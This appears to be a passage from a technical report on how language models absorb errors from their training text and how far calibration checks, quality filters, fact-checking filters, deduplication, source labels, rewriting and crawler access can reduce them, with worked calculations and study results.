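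In the study of films, songs and basketball players, confidence based on agreement averaged only 0.317 on wrong answers, without any training on which answers were right. Many of those errors were evidently unstable guesses. But *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) tested four types of detection method on errors that a model repeats across samples, and all four had serious difficulty detecting them. As models got larger, inconsistent errors became much rarer, while repeated errors did not. Taking more samples doesn't solve this. Wang and Stengel-Eskin found that 100 samples still gave worse calibration than their method did with ten calls to the model.

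Asking a different model is more promising, because different models often repeat different errors. *Too Consistent to Detect* improved detection by adding evidence from a second model's activations. An error that only one model repeats is also less likely to be a popular misconception, since other models trained on similar text should have learned it too. A second model will therefore help least with errors that many web pages share.

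### Trust in a model's own answers

A model's confidence also depends on who appears to have given the answer. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) took four-option exam questions and put each option into a conversation, either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message, changing only the apparent source. They then asked the model how likely that option was to be right.

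When asked to state their confidence as a percentage, six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families rated an answer 18 points higher on average if it appeared as their own. The gap was 27 points when they chose from a scale of phrases such as "somewhat high". For GPT-5.2, the gaps were 11 and 22 points. The models favored answers presented as their own whether those answers were right or wrong. A tendency to flatter the user would have had the opposite effect.

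Total confidence across the four options exceeded 100% in both cases, but it was higher when the answers were presented as the model's own (198% to 315%, depending on the measure) than when they were presented as the user's (135% to 243%). Developers can improve calibration without retraining by presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking for its confidence. In the six models, this reduced the expected calibration error of stated percentages by 18 points on average.

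### How much comes from human text

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested the pretrained-only versions of the six models, which gives a rough idea of how miscalibrated they are before post-training. The table shows the average ECE across the six models.

| Measure of confidence | Pretraining only | After post-training, in a chat |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Probability of "true" when asked about an answer | 0.10 | 0.29 |
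| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Phrase chosen from a scale | 0.34 | 0.50 |

The models were fairly well calibrated after pretraining when judged by answer probability, and most of the error came later. Their stated confidence was already poor after pretraining, with about two thirds of its final error. Human text may not be responsible for all of that error, because a model that has only learned to continue documents may be bad at rating answers on request. Exam questions also contain few popular myths, so the 0.06 is weak evidence of how pretrained models handle those.

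The comparison with people also suggests that models don't simply copy human overconfidence, since GPT-4o's was more than six times as large on the same questions. The models' average confidence on a question was also barely correlated with people's average confidence (0.08). This evidence is indirect, because survey respondents must answer even when they know nothing, whereas people who write web pages can choose subjects they feel sure about.

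Some model habits seem to come from human writing. In Michael and colleagues' lifespan task, 91% of the percentages from models without extended reasoning were multiples of five, and people round in the same way. When Xu and colleagues told models to answer as an expert or a layman, the models stated more confidence as experts, even though their accuracy was similar in both roles. Stereotypes in the training text are a likely source of this difference.

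Human text therefore probably explains a minor part of the overconfidence on general question sets, where ignorance and post-training seem to matter more. It should explain much more of the overconfidence on common misconceptions, because the text supplies both the wrong answer and a high probability for it. Agreement among samples and the distractor method are also least able to correct these errors.

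## Filtering, labelling and rewriting the training text

Common misconceptions are hard to detect once a model has learned them, so developers could try to remove them from the training text instead. They already discard most of the text they collect. For Beam, an open model that Reflection released in November 2026, removing duplicates and filtering cut the web text from 111 trillion tokens to 9.7 trillion, not counting a separate non-English set (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). But developers mostly select text that improves a model's abilities, and a page that repeats a popular myth can still improve them.

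### What quality filters select

A quality filter is a rule or classifier that decides which documents enter the training set. Developers usually start with simple rules that remove very short pages, repetitive pages and pages made up largely of symbols. Reflection initially computed about 40 signals for every page, including the share of words in capitals and how often the filler text "lorem ipsum" appears, but none of them measures whether the page is accurate.

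Many developers then use a classifier that scores pages by their resemblance to a reference text. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) describes the reference for GPT-3 as a mixture of Wikipedia, books and web pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three upvotes. DCLM, an influential filter from 2024, used a collection of instructions with answers and a dataset called ELI5. The answers in ELI5 come from three Reddit forums where people ask for explanations, and the dataset records each answer's upvotes, according to *Reusable Templates and Guides For Documenting Datasets and Models* (2021). For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues added two collections of chatbot conversations to DCLM's examples. A page therefore scores well if it reads like a helpful explanation, so a clear, friendly page that wrongly says knuckle cracking causes arthritis might also score well.

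FineWeb-Edu, another well-known filter from 2024, rates pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes the filter's criteria as "academic topics and polished content". Pages that meet these criteria are probably more accurate on average, but a well-written encyclopedia article with a wrong date would also meet them.

Filters for question-and-answer sites have similar limits. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) dropped Stack Overflow questions with fewer than three answers. It then used a Llama 2 model to score each question with each of its answers, and removed questions whose average score was below 0.1, to get rid of questions and answers mismatched by formatting errors. But because the filter uses the average, an insecure answer can remain if the question's other answers score well. Filtering by upvotes wouldn't solve this, since upvotes hardly distinguish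 secure from insecure code.

Classifiers also differ in which pages they rate as good. Reflection chose a small set of pages that were clearly good or clearly bad but likely to confuse a classifier. On these pages, DCLM's classifier ranked a random good page above a random bad one 65% of the time, compared with 52% for FineWeb-Edu's and 91% for Reflection's own. Guessing would give 50%. On a more typical sample of web pages, the figures were 60%, 66% and 95%, respectively. This second comparison favors Reflection's classifier because the same language model labeled both the test pages and that classifier's training examples.

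### How developers test a filter

Reflection tests a filter by training small models of increasing size with and without it. It measures each model's loss on held-out text, then calculates how much computing power the unfiltered recipe would need to match the filtered recipe's loss. By this measure, its classifier was 1.35 times as efficient as DCLM's on general web text. Reflection accepts a change if it reliably improves efficiency and doesn't lower scores on other tests.

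Like the training loss, the loss on held-out text has no term for truth. If most of the held-out pages repeat a misconception, a model that repeats it too gets a better score. Ettinger and colleagues rely more on benchmarks, with 43 tasks that cover subjects such as math, code, science, reading comprehension and trivia. These offer some protection, because a filter that removed many correct facts should lower the trivia scores. But the benchmarks they use to compare their finished base models don't include a test of popular myths, such as TruthfulQA.

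There is little direct evidence about how quality filters affect misconceptions. Some of the newer models in the TruthfulQA paper had better-filtered training text and did better than GPT-3, but they also differed from it in other ways. Surveying other filters would not help much either. Stranisci and Hardmeier read 55 technical reports and identified eight strategies for keeping harmful text out of training sets, none of which involves checking facts.

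We expect ordinary quality filters to help most with random errors, because people who write carelessly are often careless with facts too. Some filters target random errors directly. For example, Reflection converts scanned documents to text with a model that also outputs a confidence score, and discards documents whose average confidence is below 0.8. Shared errors are more likely to pass, because many appear in good writing. Errors from outdated text also pass, because an article is still well written after its facts have changed.

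### Removing copies and repeating the best pages

Developers remove duplicate documents for efficiency, but doing so can also weaken errors that spread by copying. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues removed exact copies, then near-copies, and cut the web collection from 38.7 billion documents to 9.8 billion. If a hundred sites have copied the same hoax, the model may now see it only once. Removing duplicates does little about a misconception that a hundred people hold independently and have written down in their own words.

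Developers then add back copies of the pages they consider best. Ettinger and colleagues give an example that discards the lowest-scoring 40% of pages and includes the top 5% seven times. Suppose three plainly written pages give the correct date of a battle and one polished page gives the wrong date. If the polished page appears seven times and each of the others once, the share of copies with the wrong date rises from 25% to 70%. With Reflection's limit of about two copies, it would rise to 40%. When the polished page is correct, repetition raises the share with the correct date instead, so the overall effect depends on how well quality scores track accuracy.

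### Why filtering out false statements is hard

A filter for truth would have to check individual statements, and even a good checker would flag many true statements because false ones are rare. Suppose that 300 of 10,000 statements, or 3%, are false, and that a checker catches 80% of the false statements and wrongly flags 10% of the true ones. It flags 240 false statements and 970 true ones, so only about 20% of the statements it flags are false. If a developer deletes everything it flags, 8,790 statements remain, of which 60, or 0.7%, are false. The error rate falls by more than three quarters, but the developer also loses a tenth of the true statements.

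In general, if a share $e$ of statements is false, and the checker flags a share $r$ of the false statements and $f$ of the true ones, the share of flagged statements that are false is

$$\frac{re}{re + f(1-e)}$$

The table applies this to a checker that catches 80% of false statements. The last column assumes the checker wrongly flags 10% of true statements.

| False statements in the text | Flags that are correct, if it flags 10% of true statements | Flags that are correct, if it flags 1% of true statements | False statements left |
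|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 2% | 19% | 0.07% |
| 1% | 7% | 45% | 0.2% |
| 3% | 20% | 71% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 47% | 90% | 2.4% |

Wikipedia's error rate is probably between a few tenths of a percent and a few percent, so most flags would be wrong unless the checker very rarely flagged a true statement. The contradiction finder CLAIRE wrongly flagged 3% of its sample of Wikipedia facts, and Bayer couldn't confirm about a third of the errors GPT-5 reported. The table also shows why a checker's record on one kind of text may not carry over to another. The medical knowledge-graph check's flags were correct 81.3% of the time, but this share would be lower in text with fewer errors.

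Losing true statements matters more for obscure subjects. A well-known fact appears on so many pages that some copies will survive. But the checker has a one-in-ten chance of removing a fact that appears only once, and the model may then have to guess. Deleting every document that contains a flagged statement would be much worse. An article with 50 statements, all true, would have only about a 0.5% chance ($0.9^{50}$) of surviving, assuming the checker's mistakes are independent.

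The errors that remain are also likely to be mostly popular misconceptions. Suppose 200 of the 300 false statements are random slips and 100 are popular misconceptions. A checker trained on the same web text might catch 95% of the slips but only half of the misconceptions. It would still catch 240 errors, or 80%, but misconceptions would make up 50 of the 60 errors left, up from a third before filtering. A fact filter would therefore help mostly with random errors. It could also catch outdated statements, but only if the checker's evidence was newer than the text.

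### Removing a topic

Filtering works better when the aim is to remove a whole topic. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted models to know less about biology that could help someone make a biological weapon. They removed the 8.42% of pretraining documents that contained at least two technical terms from a list they had compiled. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest.

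The filtered models did no better than guessing on questions where they had to rate each possible answer separately. Their scores on tests of unrelated abilities didn't noticeably fall. They also resisted learning the material later, even when trained on 300 million tokens of text about it. This is strong evidence that a model doesn't learn specialized facts if the training text leaves them out.

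Filtering out a falsehood is harder than filtering out a specialized topic. Documents on a specialized topic share unusual words, so a search that takes little computing power finds most of them. The version of the filter that sent suspicious documents to a classifier for a second check used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. But a page that repeats the knuckle-cracking myth and a page that debunks it contain nearly the same words. A filter that removed both would leave the model with no information about knuckle cracking, when the goal was to give it accurate information.

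Removing too much text was also less of a problem for O'Brien and colleagues than it would be for someone filtering for truth. They deliberately made their filters broad, because losing some harmless biology was better for their purpose than missing a dangerous document. When a filter for false claims removes a true statement, it removes what it was meant to keep. The researchers suspect that filtering works best for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents. Some false claims fit that description, such as a hoax on a few obscure pages, but common misconceptions appear all over the web.

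Removing a topic from the training text also doesn't stop a model from using information about it in a prompt. The filtered models did well on the questions when they were given a passage containing the answer. Similarly, a model that never saw a myth in training could repeat it from a search result.

The team also tried adding false versions of the biology texts during the last stage of training, hoping to replace dangerous knowledge with errors. They found no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and further training on these texts often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that writing each false document separately did not produce a coherent set of false beliefs. If so, this fits the evidence that a model learns errors much better when the errors are consistent with each other.

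### Letting the model judge its own training text

A developer might use the model itself to judge which statements are true. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) tested this in post-training with three 7-billion-parameter models. The researchers compared passages based on Wikipedia with passages the models had written about the same subjects. They split each passage into single claims, removed some, and merged the rest into a new training passage.

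The researchers chose which claims to remove in two ways. An external filter compared each claim with the Wikipedia article. An internal filter used a probe on the model's activations to predict whether the claim was true. They had trained the probe on claims about other subjects, using labels from the external filter, so the internal filter also depended partly on Wikipedia.

The table shows the results for one of the models, Mistral-7B. The first three columns of figures give the share of claims in its answers that Wikipedia supported.

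| Text used for further training | Biographies | Plots | Medical terms | Claims per biography | Biographies refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 13.6% | 34.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% |
| Wikipedia text | 54.9% | 34.4% | 56.8% | 10.1 | 26.9% |
| Wikipedia text, internal filter | 66.9% | 64.8% | 64.1% | 10.6 | 32.2% |
| Model's text, random claims kept | 53.4% | 52.1% | 41.1% | 12.5 | 28.5% |
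| Model's text, external filter | 69.5% | 67.5% | 60.9% | 11.2 | 27.6% |
| Model's text, internal filter | 76.6% | 70.9% | 68.8% | 10.5 | 29.3% |

The model was most accurate after training on its own text with the internal filter, even though that text was less accurate than the text from the external filter. This is probably because training on unfamiliar facts leads a model to make claims about things it hasn't learned. The internal filter's advantage was generally largest for subjects that rarely appear in web text, which is consistent with this explanation.

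The gain is smaller than it looks, because the model also wrote much less. Its biographies shrank from 63 claims to about 10, and it refused to write nearly a third of them. Keeping a random selection of claims raised accuracy on biographies from 29.6% to 53.4%, about half of the total improvement. Shorter answers presumably leave out the details that a model is most likely to get wrong.

The internal filter can also reject a lot of correct text. For Llama 2, the probe classified every claim in the Wikipedia biographies as unsupported, which left nothing to train on. This is an extreme case of the false alarms calculated above.

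The main risk for inherited errors is that the internal filter keeps a model's misconceptions. If a model has learned that knuckle cracking causes arthritis, the probe may well accept that claim and reject the correction. Suppose 70 of 100 pages repeat the myth and the other 30 deny it. If the filter removes 10% of the pages that repeat it and 80% of those that deny it, 63 and 6 remain, and the myth's share rises from 70% to 91%. The study didn't test this, and its questions about people, plots and medical terms weren't chosen to elicit myths. Its results support the internal filter as a remedy for guessing, which is a different problem from shared errors. Outdated beliefs could survive the filter for the same reason as misconceptions.

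### Source addresses as labels

Developers can also keep doubtful text and label it with its source. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes a method that puts each document's source, such as its web address, before the text. The labels are removed for the last part of training so that the model also works without them. The method sped up pretraining by as much as 33%. Adding a suitable source to the prompt also improved results on some tasks and reduced harmful outputs. The researchers don't know why the method works and didn't study how it interacts with post-training.

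Labels could make it easier for a model to learn which sources are reliable. In the earlier example of careful and careless writers, including a careful site's address in the prompt could lower the probability of the knuckle-cracking myth from 60% to 30%. Experiments by Berglund, Krasheninnikov, Li and their colleagues suggest that models can learn to treat sources differently according to their reliability, though the experiments mostly used invented sources.

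This could help with random errors and with shared errors that reliable sources avoid, but not with mistakes that Wikipedia, newspapers and textbooks all repeat. Reducing errors from outdated text would require a date as well as an address, because a 2019 article may no longer be correct even if the newspaper is reliable.

A model may also fail to use what it has learned about sources, as in the tests by Ahdritz and Kleiman. All the models in those tests gave more weight to Reddit than to the other unreliable sources. This could be because training sets favor Reddit-style answers, although nobody has tested that explanation. The models were probably not trained with systematic source labels, so the results don't show whether labels would help.

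### Rewriting before training

Another approach is to have a language model rewrite documents before another model trains on them. The clearest example is SwallowCode, a collection of Python programs that Fujii and colleagues published in 2025. According to Ettinger and colleagues, software first removes programs that have syntax errors or score poorly on a linter, a tool that checks code for common problems. A language model then rewrites the rest twice, once to improve their style and once to improve the code itself.

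Ettinger and colleagues tested this by briefly training a pretrained model further on a mixture of web text and rewritten code. With SwallowCode, the model's score on HumanEval, a set of small programming problems, rose by 10.3 points. Their own version, which they rewrote with another model for licensing reasons, raised it by 5.0 points, or 13.5 with more data. They measured these gains against the model's score before the extra training, so part of the improvement may come from training on more code, rewritten or not.

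Rewriting should work well against random errors in code, since a program can detect many of them and a language model can fix others. HumanEval doesn't show whether rewriting also removes hidden security flaws. The rewriting model could repair code that accepts every certificate, but it could also tidy the code and keep the flaw, or add new ones. The model can replace outdated commands only if it has learned the current ones.

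It is harder to tell whether a rewritten statement is true when the text is prose. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues had GPT-4o mini turn posts and comments from academic Reddit forums into multiple-choice questions, which supplied 5.9% of the tokens in a later stage of training. Adding such questions to the extra training raised scores on the MMLU exam by 3 points. *FlexOlmo* (2025) describes the same kind of rewriting with 151 selected forums and gives part of the instruction: "Convert the information in the text into academic multiple choice questions." A model that follows this instruction faithfully will also convert the mistakes in the text.

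Rewriting can even make a shared error more convincing. A forum post may be informal, contain an "I think" and have a reply that points out the mistake. When the same claim is rewritten as an exam question with one correct answer, it may lose all these signs that it could be wrong. Models tend to favor facts from formal text when two versions conflict, so the rewritten version might also have more influence. The rewriting model can correct some errors, but if it has learned the misconception, it may introduce the error into questions based on posts that were right.

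Rewritten text isn't always better than the original, either. Ettinger and colleagues tested five kinds of synthetic text from the Nemotron collection and kept only the varied questions and answers, because the other four kinds performed worse than natural text.

### Correcting the source and using newer copies

When an editor corrects a Wikipedia article, the correction can reach every model that trains on a later copy. This works for random, shared and outdated errors, as long as someone notices them. It also keeps all the true statements, whereas a filter may remove some. An AI checker is more useful here than in automatic filtering, because an editor can review each flag before changing anything. If only 20% of the flags are correct, the editor has to check about five to find one error, but no true statements are lost.

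This approach is slow and depends on volunteers, who have left some Wikipedia errors in place for more than a decade and rarely fix insecure code on Stack Overflow. Corrections also don't spread automatically to copies on other sites.

Developers could at least use the corrections that Wikipedia's editors have already made. Olmo 3's copy of Wikipedia was more than two and a half years old when the model came out. Using a newer copy would remove many outdated statements and every error that editors had fixed in the meantime, although it would also bring in new mistakes. Processing it would be a small part of the work, since Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks make up only 0.04% of the tokens in the model's pretraining text.

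When several web pages are nearly identical, Ettinger and colleagues keep the most recently collected version. This should favor corrected and updated pages, but the collection date isn't the date of the last edit. If a crawler collected the corrected original in May and an old copy from another site in June, the rule would keep the old copy. Comparing the pages' edit histories would avoid this, and public code often has such histories.

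### What crawlers can still collect

Filters can select only from pages that crawlers have collected, and reliable publishers are increasingly closing their sites to AI companies. A site's robots.txt file lists the crawlers its owner wants to keep out. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) compared these files on 3,179 reputable news sites and 493 misinformation sites, classified using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. In May 2025, 60.0% of the reputable sites disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites.

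The gap between reputable and misinformation sites in blocking AI crawlers has grown quickly. In September 2023, only 23% of reputable sites disallowed an AI crawler. The most important crawler for open models is CCBot, which collects pages for Common Crawl, the public archive that supplies about three quarters of Olmo 3's pretraining text. The share of reputable sites that disallowed CCBot rose from 4.8% in September 2023 to 48.3% in May 2025, while the share of misinformation sites that did so rose from 1.0% to 3.1%.

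If crawlers obey these requests, misinformation will make up a larger share of the news they collect. Suppose it makes up 10% of the news text on the web, and sites that disallow CCBot have as much text, on average, as the others. Removing 48.3% of the reputable text and 3.1% of the misinformation would raise misinformation's share to about 17%, before any filtering.

That is only a rough calculation, because Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues didn't check whether crawlers obeyed the robots.txt files or what developers trained on. Some sites also refuse to send pages to programs that identify themselves as AI crawlers, whatever their robots.txt files say. About the same share of reputable sites (24.8%) and misinformation sites (25.6%) refused Anthropic's ClaudeBot this way. Counting only the robots.txt files therefore somewhat exaggerates the difference in access.

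Blocking probably affects shared and outdated errors more than random ones. If fact-checks and careful reporting disappear from the collection while the false stories they correct remain, a larger share of the text will repeat the false version. Archives made before the blocks still contain older articles from reputable sites, so the missing text is mostly recent. A model may therefore be trained on a newspaper's original report but not its later correction.
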